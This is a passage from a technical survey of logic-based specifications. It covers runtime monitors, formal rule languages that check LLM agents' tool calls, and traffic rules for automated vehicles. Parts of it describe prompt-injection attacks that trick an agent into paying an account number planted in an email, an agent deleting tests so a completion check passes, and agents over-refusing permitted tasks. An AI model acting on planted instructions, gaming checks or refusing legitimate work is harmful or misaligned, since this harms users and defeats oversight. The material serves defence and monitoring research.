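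| 3 | yes | no | 10.41 s | 33.69 s |
| 3 | yes | yes | 16.07 s | 46.88 s |

With a time variable, the monitor goes through the later frames again for each possible starting frame, so doubling the number of frames should take about four times as long. The measured factors are between 2.9 and 4.1. Each nested object variable multiplies the worst-case time by the number of objects, so for a formula with three of them, doubling the objects should multiply the time by eight. On 25 frames with at most 5, 10, 20 and 40 objects, the monitor took 0.06, 0.44, 2.4 and 20 seconds, roughly as expected. These times are acceptable for analysing recordings, and most requirements need few nested variables. The examples in the paper have at most five.

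A monitor that runs alongside the system must also handle formulas that refer to the future. The stabilisation requirement in Signal First-Order Logic refers to times up to 18 units ahead, 10 for the delay and 8 for the stable period. Chalupa and colleagues shift such formulas into the past, so that at time t the monitor gives the verdict for time t − 18 and can discard older data. This shift is impossible if there is no limit on how far ahead a formula refers.

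They measured the average time their prototype needed for each new sample:

| System | Requirement | Time per sample | Sampling interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery drone | limit on velocity | 0.002 s | 0.1 s |
| Delivery drone | smooth motion | 0.005 s | 0.1 s |
| Delivery drone | distance from eight other drones | 0.014 s | 0.1 s |
| Delivery drone | all three | 0.021 s | 0.1 s |
| F-16 | altitude within range | 0.002 s | 0.033 s |
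| F-16 | airspeed within range | 0.002 s | 0.033 s |
| F-16 | recovery after low altitude | 0.210 s | 0.033 s |
| F-16 | all three | 0.532 s | 0.033 s |

The drone monitor easily keeps up, but monitoring the recovery requirement is much slower. This requirement has two nested quantifiers over time and looks 20 seconds ahead, so the monitor has to store more than 600 samples. Chalupa and colleagues consider it too slow for control but fast enough for warnings. That seems optimistic for long flights, because 33 seconds of flight take about 210 seconds to process and the monitor falls further behind with every sample. STL can also express this requirement, so a specialised STL monitor would be the better choice.

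### Which kind of specification to use

In the table, "first-order" means having variables for objects or data values.

| | Propositional | First-order |
|---|---|---|
| What it expresses | the order and timing of named facts | also what happens to the same object or value in different states |
| Size | grows with every object that needs its own proposition | the same for any number of objects |
| Satisfiability | decidable, PSPACE-complete | undecidable, but EXPSPACE-complete for some monodic fragments |
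| Verification | automatic for finite models | automatic for finite models at a higher cost, otherwise with ranks and invariants from the user |
| Synthesis | decidable, doubly exponential time | no general algorithm |
| Monitoring | cheap, with fixed memory | cost multiplied by the number of objects for each nested quantifier, and memory that can grow |
| Tool support | mature model checkers such as Spin and NuSMV | solvers such as Z3, and mostly research prototypes for monitoring |
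| Reuse in a new scene | needs a new labelling function or new propositions | needs no change to the formula if its domain includes the new objects |

Propositional specifications suit synthesis, and also verification when the map and the objects are fixed, as for a robot in a known building. First-order specifications are better for monitoring traffic or software logs, where nobody knows in advance which objects will appear. They are also the only option for a proof that has to cover any number of objects, though someone has to find the invariants.

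An engineer can also write the requirement once with quantifiers, expand it for each scene that needs synthesis or model checking, and use the quantified original for monitoring. A controller synthesised for three obstacles is not guaranteed to meet the requirement when a fourth appears, but the monitor still checks the fourth if the sensors detect it.

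## Formulas over the call logs of language-model agents

The trajectory of a language-model agent is the log of its tool calls, such as looking up an order or sending an email. Each entry contains the tool's name, arguments and output, and can also contain facts read from a database just before the call. State quantifiers range over positions in the log, and object quantifiers range over values such as customers, orders and files.

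Suppose a shop's customer-service agent must authenticate a customer before reading an order. With the propositions "authenticate" and "read", the rule is (¬read U authenticate) ∨ G ¬read. Here is a log that satisfies it:

| Position | Call | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | find user by Ana's email address | user 17 (Ana) |
| 1 | read order 501 | Ana's order |
| 2 | read order 502 | Ben's order |

At position 2 the agent reads out Ben's order to Ana. The propositions record that somebody authenticated and that the agent read some order, but not whose order it was. A formula with variables can link the two:

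∀i ∀o: read(o, i) → ∃j < i ∃u: authenticated(u, j) ∧ owner(o) = u

For i = 2 and o = 502, the only authenticated user is 17, who doesn't own the order, so the formula is false. Expanding the formula for a shop with 10,000 customers and 50,000 orders would take 60,000 propositions, and the list would need updating after every sale.

### Agent-C

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a rule language with a program that checks each tool call before it runs. The language has five basic forms. In the table, P and Q are tools, φ is a test on one call and ψ is a test on two calls together.

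| Form | Meaning | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Forall(P, φ) | every call of P passes φ | ∀t: P(t) → φ(t) |
| Exists(P, φ) | some call of P passes φ | ∃t: P(t) ∧ φ(t) |
| Before(P, φ, Q, ψ) | every call of P that passes φ has a matching earlier call of Q | ∀t: P(t) ∧ φ(t) → ∃s < t: Q(s) ∧ ψ(t, s) |
| After(P, φ, Q, ψ) | every call of P that passes φ has a matching later call of Q | ∀t: P(t) ∧ φ(t) → ∃s > t: Q(s) ∧ ψ(t, s) |
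| Seq(P, φ, Q, ψ) | a call of P that passes φ occurs, and a matching call of Q follows | ∃t ∃s > t: P(t) ∧ φ(t) ∧ Q(s) ∧ ψ(t, s) |

A log without any call of P satisfies Before and After, but it violates Seq.

In the rule about orders, P is the tool that reads an order, φ is always true, and Q looks up a user by email address. The test ψ checks that the lookup succeeded, the order exists, and the returned user owns the order. The log doesn't show who owns an order that the agent has not yet read, so Agent-C lets tool developers supply read-only functions, such as order_belongs_to, that fetch such facts from the tool's own data.

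The shop's policy also lets customers identify themselves by name and zip code. Each Before formula names only one earlier tool, and joining two of them with "or" to cover both methods makes the rule slightly too strict. Suppose Ana identifies herself by email and the agent reads her order, then Ben identifies himself by name and zip code and the agent reads his. Each read has a suitable earlier lookup, but neither formula is true of both reads, so the whole rule is false. The joined rule matches the policy if only one customer takes part in the conversation.

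Agent-C checks a proposed call in four steps:

1. It reads the facts that the rules need from the tools' data.
2. It adds the call to the log and translates the log and the rules into first-order logic.
3. It asks the solver Z3 whether some continuation of this log satisfies the rules.
4. If Z3 answers yes, the call runs. Otherwise Agent-C rejects it and the model tries again, up to a set limit.

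If the agent proposes to read order 502, Z3 finds that no continuation can satisfy the rule, because later calls cannot change the past. A rule such as "close every file you open" remains satisfiable as long as the run can continue. Satisfiability is undecidable for first-order rules in general, so Z3 may not reach an answer within its two-minute limit. Agent-C then rejects the call, which may prevent the agent from completing a task but cannot cause a violation.

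### The retail and airline tests

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a collection of customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. They used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, and for each setting they wrote 17 adversarial tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. The table gives percentages without and with Agent-C for two leading models of 2025. A task counts as completed only if the run also conforms to the policy.

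| Measure | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance, retail | 115 | 93.0 → 100 | 91.9 → 100 |
| Conformance, retail adversarial | 17 | 23.5 → 100 | 70.6 → 100 |
| Conformance, airline | 50 | 70.0 → 100 | 71.3 → 100 |
| Conformance, airline adversarial | 17 | 47.1 → 100 | 78.4 → 100 |
| Completed, retail | 115 | 76.5 → 80.5 | 71.0 → 73.6 |
| Completed, airline | 50 | 42.0 → 43.5 | 38.0 → 42.8 |

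Over all 199 tasks, conformance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The paper's summary also reports that the share of tasks completed rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Weighting the table's figures by the number of tasks gives lower completion rates, rising from 66% to 69% for Claude and from 61% to 64% for GPT-5, but each model still gains about three percentage points.

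Agent-C reaches 100% compliance by design. It never runs a call that makes a violation certain, and Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends normally satisfies the rules. They also report no harm in the adversarial tasks, but this follows from 100% compliance because they count a run as harmful only if it violates the policy. The agents still completed as many tasks as before, or slightly more, which is the informative result.

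The 100% figure measures conformance to the written formula. One policy in the retail tests requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an *existing* gift card. The formula tests whether the payment method matches the original or has "gift_card" in its name, but not whether the gift card is an existing one. Unless the refund tool checks this, a run can satisfy the formula and violate the policy. *PolicyBank* (2026) makes the general point that enforcement systems assume a complete and correct specification and "faithfully enforce the flawed specification" when it has gaps.

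### AgentLTL

Elkoussy and Perez's language, AgentLTL, can block calls too, but it also scores finished runs. Its data quantifiers range over finite lists that a small program extracts from the log. In one of Elkoussy and Perez's test runs, a tool returned the numbers 8, 2 and 46, and the agent had to process each of them with another tool, tool_b:

∀x ∈ numbers: CalledWith(tool_b, i = x)

Once the log supplies the list, AgentLTL expands this formula into three tests, one per number. It does not check any number that the extracting program misses.

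AgentLTL also has a test called Before, but it differs from Agent-C's. In AgentLTL, Before(a, b) compares only the first call of a with the first call of b, and it is false if either never occurs. On Ana's log, Before(authenticate, read) is true. AgentLTL can express the link between user and order, but only with a quantifier or a custom test.

A finished run gets a *compliance score*, which is 1 minus the violated rules' share of the total rule weight. The rule about the overall order of calls has weight 4, rules about the order of particular pairs and the number of calls have weight 3, and rules about exact arguments have weight 1. In one example the weights add up to 46.5, so a run that violates only the rule about overall order scores 1 − 4/46.5 = 0.91. Because a run can score high despite a serious violation, a rule that the agent must never break needs its own verdict.

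Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 kinds of task at five levels of difficulty, with 360 runs per model in each of three settings. The tools did simple arithmetic, so that a program could derive the rules and the right answer from a reference run. In the second setting, AgentLTL blocked a violating call with a warning but let it through if the model immediately repeated it. In the third, AgentLTL ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

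| Model | Correct answers, unaided | Score, unaided | Score, warnings | Score, stopped after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.9% | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.3% | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 82.8% | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.8% | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4% | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 32.5% | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
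| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.6% | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |

Warnings raised the scores of five models. Stopping the run gave three models their lowest scores, because they could no longer recover from a mistake. Most violations concerned order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed the prescribed overall order in 15% of cases, although 94% of its answers were correct. Some of these violations may be harmless, since the rules come from a single reference run and can penalise another order that works equally well.

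The compliance score can also serve as a reward. Elkoussy and Perez fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B on 300 simplified tasks. Half the reward was this score, a quarter was for the correct answer and a quarter was for similarity to the reference run. On the full benchmark, the average score rose from 0.56 to 0.78 and correct answers from 13% to 57%, while the average number of calls fell from 50 to 9. On 39 tasks with patterns absent from training, correct answers rose from 8% to 46%. The model evidently learned more than fixed sequences of calls, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain is due to the formulas, because the other half of the reward also favoured correct runs.

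### The entity rule

One AgentLTL rule concerns the agent's final answer. Every entity in the answer, such as a file path, an identifier or a number, must appear in the output of some tool:

∀e ∈ entities(answer): e ∈ entities(tool outputs)

The rule is meant to catch answers that the model recalls from training or makes up. Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where particular functions and classes were defined in 16 public Python projects, and gave them tools to list and read files. With an ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered 49.7% of the questions correctly, but none of these answers satisfied the rule, apparently because the model had relied on memory.

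When a stricter prompt told the models to use only retrieved evidence or refuse, more answers satisfied the rule, but for the larger models most of the additional ones were refusals. A refusal contains no entities, so a "for every entity" formula is true of it, as it is of an empty scene. A formula that is true for a reason unrelated to its purpose is *vacuously satisfied*. Adding a second condition, that the answer contains at least one entity, would separate supported answers from refusals.

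The rule also does not check whether an answer is correct. With the ordinary prompt, 48.4% of the answers from the smaller Qwen3.5-9B satisfied the rule but were wrong. A path can appear in a directory listing without being the answer to the question. When Elkoussy and Perez had another language model judge whether the log supported each claim, the judge accepted 6.4% of the answers, while the rule accepted 20.9%.

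### "Eventually" rules during a run

Both languages can express "every search must eventually lead to a citation", G (search → F cite), but no check on an unfinished run can refute this liveness property, because the next call could always be the citation. Blocking some other call would not help, because that call doesn't violate anything. AgentLTL therefore checks such rules only after the run is over. Agent-C lets the run continue and checks the rules again when the model tries to finish. If a required call is still missing, the run ends with an error status.

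If the rule has a deadline, such as a citation within five steps of the first search, AgentLTL can enforce it during the run. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a system, ContrAgent, that handles the version without a deadline by keeping a list of pending duties and reminding the agent of them at the end of the session. ContrAgent reports a violation only if a duty is still open after the reminder.

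### Languages that judge one step at a time

Many rule languages for agents check only the call the agent is about to make. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, a bank transfer triggers the rule, which checks whether the recipient is a family member and asks the user if not. In temporal logic this is G (transfer ∧ ¬to-family → ask-user), a single "always" around a test on one state. A rule in *AutoSpec* (2026) likewise blocks a destructive file operation unless the file is temporary. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses Cedar, an authorization language from Amazon Web Services whose policies permit or forbid individual requests.

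Such rules are easy to read and often sufficient. AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions in its developers' tests. It did less well on the τ-bench policies, many of which depend on earlier calls. Kamath and colleagues tested both AgentSpec and Agent-C with the open model Qwen3-32B as the agent. On the retail tasks, conformance was 84% under AgentSpec and 100% under Agent-C, and the agent completed 37% and 53% of tasks respectively. On the airline tasks, conformance under AgentSpec was 79%, but the agent completed slightly more tasks than under Agent-C, 39% against 36%. Kamath and colleagues wrote the rules for both systems, so someone with more experience of AgentSpec might have got better results from it.

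A test on one step can also use history if a program stores the relevant facts. ContrAgent's formulas are propositional, but the program behind them keeps counters and named values, such as the caller's identity, so "the order's owner is the stored caller" is an ordinary atomic proposition. This is enough for one customer at a time. If the agent has to track many open files or unpaid invoices, the program has to store a list and search it, which amounts to writing a quantifier in code.

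Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of customer-service procedures, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and 40 tasks in each of seven domains:

| Setting | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges every call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

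The prompt and the second model made the agent refuse many things the procedure allowed. Checking formulas avoided most of these refusals and added only 0.135 seconds to a typical task.

Xiao and colleagues also applied 37 rules to recorded runs from τ²-bench, the successor of τ-bench, which judges success by the final state of the database. Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of the tasks in each domain on all four attempts, but for every one of these tasks it broke a rule in at least one attempt. Almost all its successful runs violated a ban on writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, though doing so probably harms nobody. Without that rule, the share of tasks completed four times with no violation rose from 0 to between 19% and 59%.

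*VIGIL* (2026) is closer to AgentLTL. It turns a run into a collection of facts and writes the policy in terms of the actions, argument names and values that occurred in that run.

### What other researchers found on recorded logs

Agent-C's and AgentLTL's results come from their own developers. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested the general approach with an existing monitor, MonPoly, on logs that others had recorded. MonPoly's language combines quantifiers over data with time limits. Their five general rules have the form "a risky action needs an earlier approval", for example:

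G ∀a (destructive(a) → approved(a) at some earlier step)

The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text is planted to misdirect the agent, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. This is because AgentDojo's logs contain no approvals, so the formula's right-hand side is always false. The formula reduces to "no risky actions", which a list of forbidden tools could express just as well.

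A rule that used data in the log did better. In the banking tasks, two runs can make the same three calls: read the inbox, list past transactions, send money. In the legitimate run, the recipient appears among the past transactions, while in the attack, the recipient's account number appears only in the text of an email. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a rule that every recipient must have appeared earlier in the account data. Compared with flagging all unapproved payments, this rule reduced false alarms from 11 to 6 of 25 harmless runs, but detection fell from 79% to 70%. On 700 harmless runs from many models, it removed 75 false alarms and added none.

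The results also depended on the labelling function, which classified tools by parts of their names. At first, it treated "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval, so it labelled tools for the chat program Slack as approvals. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%.

### What a log leaves out

A formula can only test what the logs record. Kekatos and colleagues searched three collections of logs and found explicit approvals in none of 6,899 AgentDojo runs, 6 of 483 runs in a second collection and 2 of 571 in a third. None of the collections recorded the time of a call or the state of the data before and after it. Nobody could use these logs to check a rule such as "export data only within 24 hours of consent", even though the rule is easy to write. Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve facts for each event, including the time, the source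 of the data and an identifier for the approval.

Better recording is not enough when the user has no chance to approve anything, as in AgentDojo, where the user writes one message and then the agent works alone. In τ-bench, the customer keeps talking to the agent, and 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contain a message that grants permission before the agent changes any data.

The customer's message is free text, so somebody has to decide whether it means yes. Kamath and colleagues added to their tests a tool called action_confirmed, which records the customer's approval in the log. A formula can require this entry before a refund, but whether the entry is justified depends on how the language model interpreted the message.

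Formulas over call logs also do not capture the calls' effects in the world. The log may contain "refund issued" because the tool reported it, but the money may never arrive. Agent-C assumes that nothing else changes the tools' data while it checks a call, which is unlikely in a busy shop. Blocking a call can also interrupt a transaction, a problem Elkoussy and Perez warn about. If a monitor stops an agent between cancelling one flight and booking the next, the customer has no flight, even though every call that ran was allowed.

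Some harms are entirely in the wording, such as unsafe advice or a leaked secret. R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe, contains many such harms. Kekatos and colleagues' general rules found 24% of the unsafe records, whereas ContrAgent found 87%. ContrAgent's rules were based on R-Judge's list of risks and could search text for patterns, which probably explains much of the difference. It is less clear how well such rules would detect kinds of harm not on the list.

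People also disagree about what a policy requires. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), human annotators judged whether agents on τ²-bench had complied with the written policy, and agreed in only 65% to 74% of cases. None of the automatic evaluators did better than a program that always answered "compliant". The paper recommends turning each clause of a policy into a predicate on individual events, and keeping a separate list of the clauses that need interpretation.

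## Where a formula departs from the informal requirement

A formula can be true of a trajectory that its author would reject. One way to find these mismatches is to search for a trajectory that satisfies the formula but defeats its purpose, repair the formula, and search again. For example, the requirement for a driverless van might be "deliver the parcel without endangering anyone".

### Satisfaction by inaction

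A van that stays in the depot satisfies G ¬collision, the obvious first formula. Adding the goal gives G ¬collision ∧ F delivered, which the parked van violates.

The repaired formula can be impossible to satisfy, for example when the police have closed the customer's street. An engineer might therefore change it to G ¬collision ∧ F (delivered ∨ returned), which also accepts a return to the depot. But a van that drives round the block and comes back with the parcel satisfies this version. To rule that out, the formula must allow a return only when delivery was impossible, which requires a definition of "impossible".

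A van can also get stuck in the middle of a trip. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), a survey of traffic law in automated driving, describes a car at a four-way stop that never edges forward. The car might wait forever because human drivers expect some assertiveness, but edging forward too early can be a violation. A deadline would make the long wait a violation too, but it would not resolve the conflict between the rules.

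### Conditions that never arise

The van should also stop for people at crossings: G (person → F[0,3] stopped), where "person" means that someone is waiting at a crossing ahead. A van with broken brakes satisfies this rule vacuously if nobody ever waits at a crossing.

According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper about software that controls AI agents, Beer and colleagues published an efficient method for detecting such cases in 2001. Kupferman and Vardi gave a more general definition in 2003: a formula holds vacuously if some part of it does not affect the result. When that part occurs only once, the test is simple. For "stopped", it has three steps:

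1. Replace "stopped" with whichever constant, true or false, makes the formula harder to satisfy. Here that is "false".
2. Simplify the result. Since F[0,3] false can never hold, the formula becomes G ¬person.
3. Check the new formula on the same model or log. If it is true, nobody ever waited at a crossing, so the van's ability to stop did not matter.

A formula is hardest to satisfy when the condition to the left of its arrow is always true. Replacing "person" with "true" in G(person → F[0,3] stopped) gives G F[0,3] stopped. A parked van satisfies this stricter formula, so it also satisfies the original, whether or not anyone is waiting.

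Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, apply such checks before and during testing. Before testing, their program looks for formulas that are always true or always false, and for parts that are redundant or have no effect. During testing, it identifies runs that satisfy a rule only vacuously. The first half of "speed stays above 80 and stays above 100" is redundant, but a program can't detect this if it treats the two conditions as unrelated propositions. Dokhanchi and colleagues therefore convert such conditions into ranges that don't overlap.

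Learning programs can also settle on vacuous behaviour. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) gives an example on a small grid with the formula F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G (act → F reset). One path visits a cell labelled "act" and later one labelled "reset", while another avoids "act" altogether. Both reach the goal in eight moves and earn the same reward, but the formula requires a visit to "reset" only on the path that visits "act".

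Bacchiani scores this as the share of successful runs in which the chosen part of the formula made no difference. Suppose the van satisfies its rules in 90 of 100 runs, and in 18 of those 90 it had to stop for somebody. The score for "stopped" is then 1 − 18/90 = 0.8. To interpret it, we need the lowest score that any sufficiently successful policy could get. If the lowest possible score is also 0.8, people rarely wait at crossings, but if it is 0.2, the van has learned to avoid crossings it could have used.

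Bacchiani proves that weakening a rule, retraining the policy and comparing the results can be a misleading test of whether the rule influenced training. The original and weakened objectives may share the same best policies, and any difference between the two trained policies could then come from how the learner breaks ties.

A vacuous result means evidence is missing, but the van may have done nothing wrong, since avoiding a busy school crossing is sensible. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that users of these tools do not regard every vacuity as a problem, and that some kinds take a lot of computation to detect. The remedy is usually a test in which somebody waits at a crossing. Adding F person to the van's specification would be a mistake, because the van would then have to seek out pedestrians.

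The same problem occurs in software that runs AI agents, where a hand-written check often decides whether a task is finished. If the agent has deleted every test, a check that all tests pass still succeeds. *Bounded Loops* points out that no automatic vacuity detection exists for such checks.

### Harms that no predicate names

The van could deliver its parcels, hit nothing and stop at crossings, but still pass a cyclist with 30 cm to spare, so that the cyclist swerves into the kerb and falls. It could then leave a parcel on a wheelchair ramp. This run satisfies all the formulas because none of them tests for either harm.

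We can add a rule that the van must stay at least 1.5 m away from cyclists when passing them, and another that it must not leave parcels in people's way. Each rule requires a threshold and a program that can recognise the situation, and the list will never be complete. A single predicate such as "endangers" would cover everything, but only if somebody can define it.

Sogokon and colleagues discuss one attempt to define the "reasonable care" that drivers owe each other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye proposed *responsibility-sensitive safety* (RSS), which turns five common-sense rules into mathematics. The rules cover hitting vehicles from behind, reckless cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and avoidable accidents. Any such definition has to follow social norms, which can change after the formula is written.

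Another approach is to base the definition on how drivers behave. In *No driver, No Regulation?*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) turned Chinese traffic law into formulas. The law does not define "not hinder", so to decide when a lane change hinders the vehicle behind, they examined recorded lane changes in which the vehicle behind in the new lane was within 30 m. When the gap was between 14 and 20 m, most of the vehicles behind decelerated at less than 0.35 m/s², which Yu and colleagues took to be ordinary caution. They therefore set the minimum gap at 14 m.

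This threshold reflects what drivers tolerated in those recordings of congested highways, so it may not be safe elsewhere. The gap doesn't depend on speed, though a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h covers 14 m in half a second.

### A graze and a fatal crash

G ¬collision is false whether the van scratches a bollard or kills somebody, so its truth value cannot rank the two by severity. After the first collision, the formula stays false whatever the van does for the rest of the run, so a planner that only tries to satisfy it has no reason to avoid a second collision. It also has no reason to brake when a collision has become inevitable. Uber's test car in Tempe had a similar gap, since its software did not use emergency braking to reduce the severity of a crash it could no longer prevent.

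A margin based on distance can't distinguish a van's collision at 1 m/s from one at 10 m/s, because the distance is zero in both. Impact speed or energy would distinguish them, since the faster collision has 100 times the energy. A specification can also treat people and objects separately, for example by forbidding all contact with people but allowing contact with objects at speeds below 0.5 m/s.

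Engineers who make these repairs have to compare harms. Five collisions at 3 m/s have less total energy than one at 10 m/s, but they may injure more people. Engineers don't need to make this comparison with the formula G ¬collision, because it treats all collisions as equally unacceptable.

### What other people are assumed to do

No van can guarantee that nobody will drive into it. Engineers therefore write down what they assume about others. Sogokon and colleagues cite the proposal by Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia to state these assumptions as part of a contract. This is the *assumption-guarantee form*:

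(G others-keep-distance) → (G ¬contact)

A formula might require a van to avoid contact if other drivers always keep a safe distance. If one driver follows too closely for a second in the evening, this condition is false for the whole day, so the formula is true even if the van hit a wall that morning.

The formula ¬contact W ¬others-keep-distance fixes this by requiring the van to avoid contact until somebody breaks the assumption. The van can still get around it by cutting in 5 m ahead of a car. That car is then too close, and from then on the formula permits anything. A stricter version would excuse contact only with the driver who broke the assumption, and only if the van didn't cause the breach, so it would need a definition of fault.

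Assumptions also need to be realistic. In the German recordings that Esterle and colleagues examined, drivers failed to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead about 8% of the time. The assumption would be false on most long drives, so the guarantee would rarely apply. Another option is to anticipate other drivers' violations. Manas and colleagues report that Gressenbuch and Althoff trained a neural network to predict whether another vehicle was about to break a traffic rule, using the margins of the traffic-rule formulas.

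According to Sogokon and colleagues, critics of RSS object that it ensures the car cannot be blamed for an accident, when the aim should be to avoid accidents altogether. The criticism is fair for any contract that excuses the van as soon as somebody else makes a mistake. But RSS's fifth rule requires a car to avoid any accident it can without causing another.

### Exceptions

The rule G (red → ¬enter) forbids the van from entering a junction on red. Suppose a police officer waves it through a red light to make room for an ambulance. If the van stays where it is, it satisfies the formula but blocks the ambulance.

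Esterle and colleagues have a systematic way to add exceptions. They split each rule into a premise and a conclusion, collect the exceptions from the legal text and add the negation of each one to the premise. The rule about red lights becomes G (red ∧ ¬directed → ¬enter), where "directed" means that a police officer is telling the van to go. Their rule against overtaking on the right has a longer premise:

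¬diverging-lane ∧ ¬acceleration-lane ∧ ¬dense-traffic ∧ (¬built-up-area ∨ motorway)

Without the brackets, the ban would apply on every motorway, even in dense traffic, where German law allows faster driving on the right. The law also makes an exception for deceleration lanes next to slow or stationary traffic. The formula has no separate test for these lanes, so it applies the exception only when the traffic also counts as dense.

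Each exception adds a fact that the van has to recognise, and a wrong label can stop the rule from applying. If the van mistakes a builder in a yellow jacket for a police officer, the formula no longer forbids it from entering on red.

*Defeasible* rules keep the exceptions separate. Such a rule applies unless a stronger rule overrides it:

- Rule 1: if the light is red, the van must not enter.
- Rule 2: if a police officer directs the van to go, it must enter.
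- Rule 2 overrides rule 1.

When the light is red and no officer is present, only rule 1 applies and the van waits. If an officer waves the van on, both rules apply and rule 2 overrides rule 1. An engineer can later add "if a person is in the way, the van must not enter", and let it override rule 2, without rewriting either existing rule. But a new rule can reverse a conclusion that used to hold, so engineers have to repeat earlier checks whenever they add one.

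Manas and colleagues describe Manas and Paschke's approach to traffic rules, which places layers of exceptions above each basic rule. For example, "Do not cross a solid line" has an exception for passing a stalled vehicle with caution. A monitor that includes these layers can record both that a car crossed the line and that the crossing was allowed.

### Rules that conflict

Suppose a truck has broken down in front of the van, next to a solid line, and the parcel is due in ten minutes. The van has three options:

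| Option | Too close to a person by | Time over the solid line | Late by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the tow truck | 0 m | 0 s | 30 min |
| Cross the line when the road is clear | 0 m | 4 s | 0 min |
| Drive along the pavement past a pedestrian | 0.5 m | 0 s | 0 min |

Each option breaks one rule, so the conjunction of the three rules is false whatever the van does. *STLSat* (2026) describes a tool that decides whether a set of requirements in signal temporal logic is consistent, and notes that such tools can identify which requirements conflict. But the van's rules are consistent on an empty road, so a program finds the conflict only if someone adds the broken-down truck and the limited options to the formulas.

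*Minimum-violation planning* chooses the option that violates the rules least. With ranked rules, the planner compares violations of the most important rule first and uses the next rule only to break ties. If the order is people, then the line, then the deadline, the van waits for the tow truck. If the deadline ranks above the line, the van crosses the line. It would do so even to arrive one second less late, because a strict ranking allows no trade-offs.

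Censi and colleagues call a ranked set of rules a *rulebook*. As Manas and colleagues describe it, ethical rules such as not harming pedestrians come first, then traffic law, and then local customs such as zipper merging, in which vehicles from two lanes take turns where one lane ends. The ranking depends on the country. In Germany, zipper merging is a traffic law, so it would rank one level higher.

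German law also contains two rules that conflict. Esterle and colleagues point out that traffic on the main carriageway has right of way, while the zipper rule requires drivers to let others in. The law does not define the zipper rule as an exception, so an engineer who ranks the two rules is making a choice that the law leaves open. If a driver refuses to let another in, the merging driver may not force their way in, and courts often divide the blame after an accident.

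Priorities also make checking harder. A log is enough to establish that the van crossed a solid line for 4 seconds, but checking that this was the smallest possible violation requires comparing the run with what the van could have done instead. The requirement therefore now involves a trajectory quantifier.

### Traffic rules tested on human drivers

Researchers can check a formula against real driving by applying it to recorded traffic. Esterle and colleagues tested theirs on two merging scenes, one from Germany and one from China, in INTERACTION, a public dataset that focuses on dense traffic.

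| Rule | Violations in Germany | Violations in China |
|---|---|---|
| Take turns when lanes merge | about 1% of vehicles | more than 2% of vehicles |
| Keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead | about 8% of the time | about 4% of the time |
| Leave a safe distance behind when changing lanes | about a quarter of lane changes | about a quarter of lane changes |

A violation can mean that the driver drove badly or that the formula misstates the requirement. Esterle and colleagues suggest that a violation rate close to 100% would probably indicate an error in the formula. A rate near zero does not show that the formula is correct, because a rule whose condition never arises is never violated. The rate also depends on the denominator. Each lane change counts for a single instant, so unsafe lane changes are a tiny fraction of total driving time, but they are one in four of all lane changes.

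The violation rate for lane changes probably reflects the formula more than the drivers' behavior. The formula requires the full safe distance, but German courts allow an overtaking driver to make the driver behind slow down if this can be done safely. In a dense merging scene, the driver behind may have just eased off in many of the recorded violations. Checking how hard those drivers braked would help settle the question.

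Drivers in the Chinese scene were much more likely than those in the German one to overtake without the required speed advantage of 10 km/h. Esterle and colleagues suggest that differences in regulation, local interpretation or traffic may explain this. A lower official threshold is unlikely to be the reason, since the Chinese driving standard that Yu and colleagues cite recommends a larger difference, 15 km/h.

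Yu and colleagues applied their own formulas to Chinese recordings of a congested highway and an intersection. Their results include clear examples of both kinds of failure:

| Recorded violation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A car follows another at 70 km/h with a gap of 8.12 m | Bad driving: the gap is only about 0.4 seconds long |
| A car drives at 58 km/h in a lane with a minimum speed of 110 km/h | Bad formula: in congestion, nobody could drive at 110 km/h |
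| Many cars leave their "virtual lane" while turning at the intersection | Bad formula: the lanes are exact circular arcs with no tolerance |
| Cars drive through yellow lights | Deliberate: China punishes this much less severely than running a red light |

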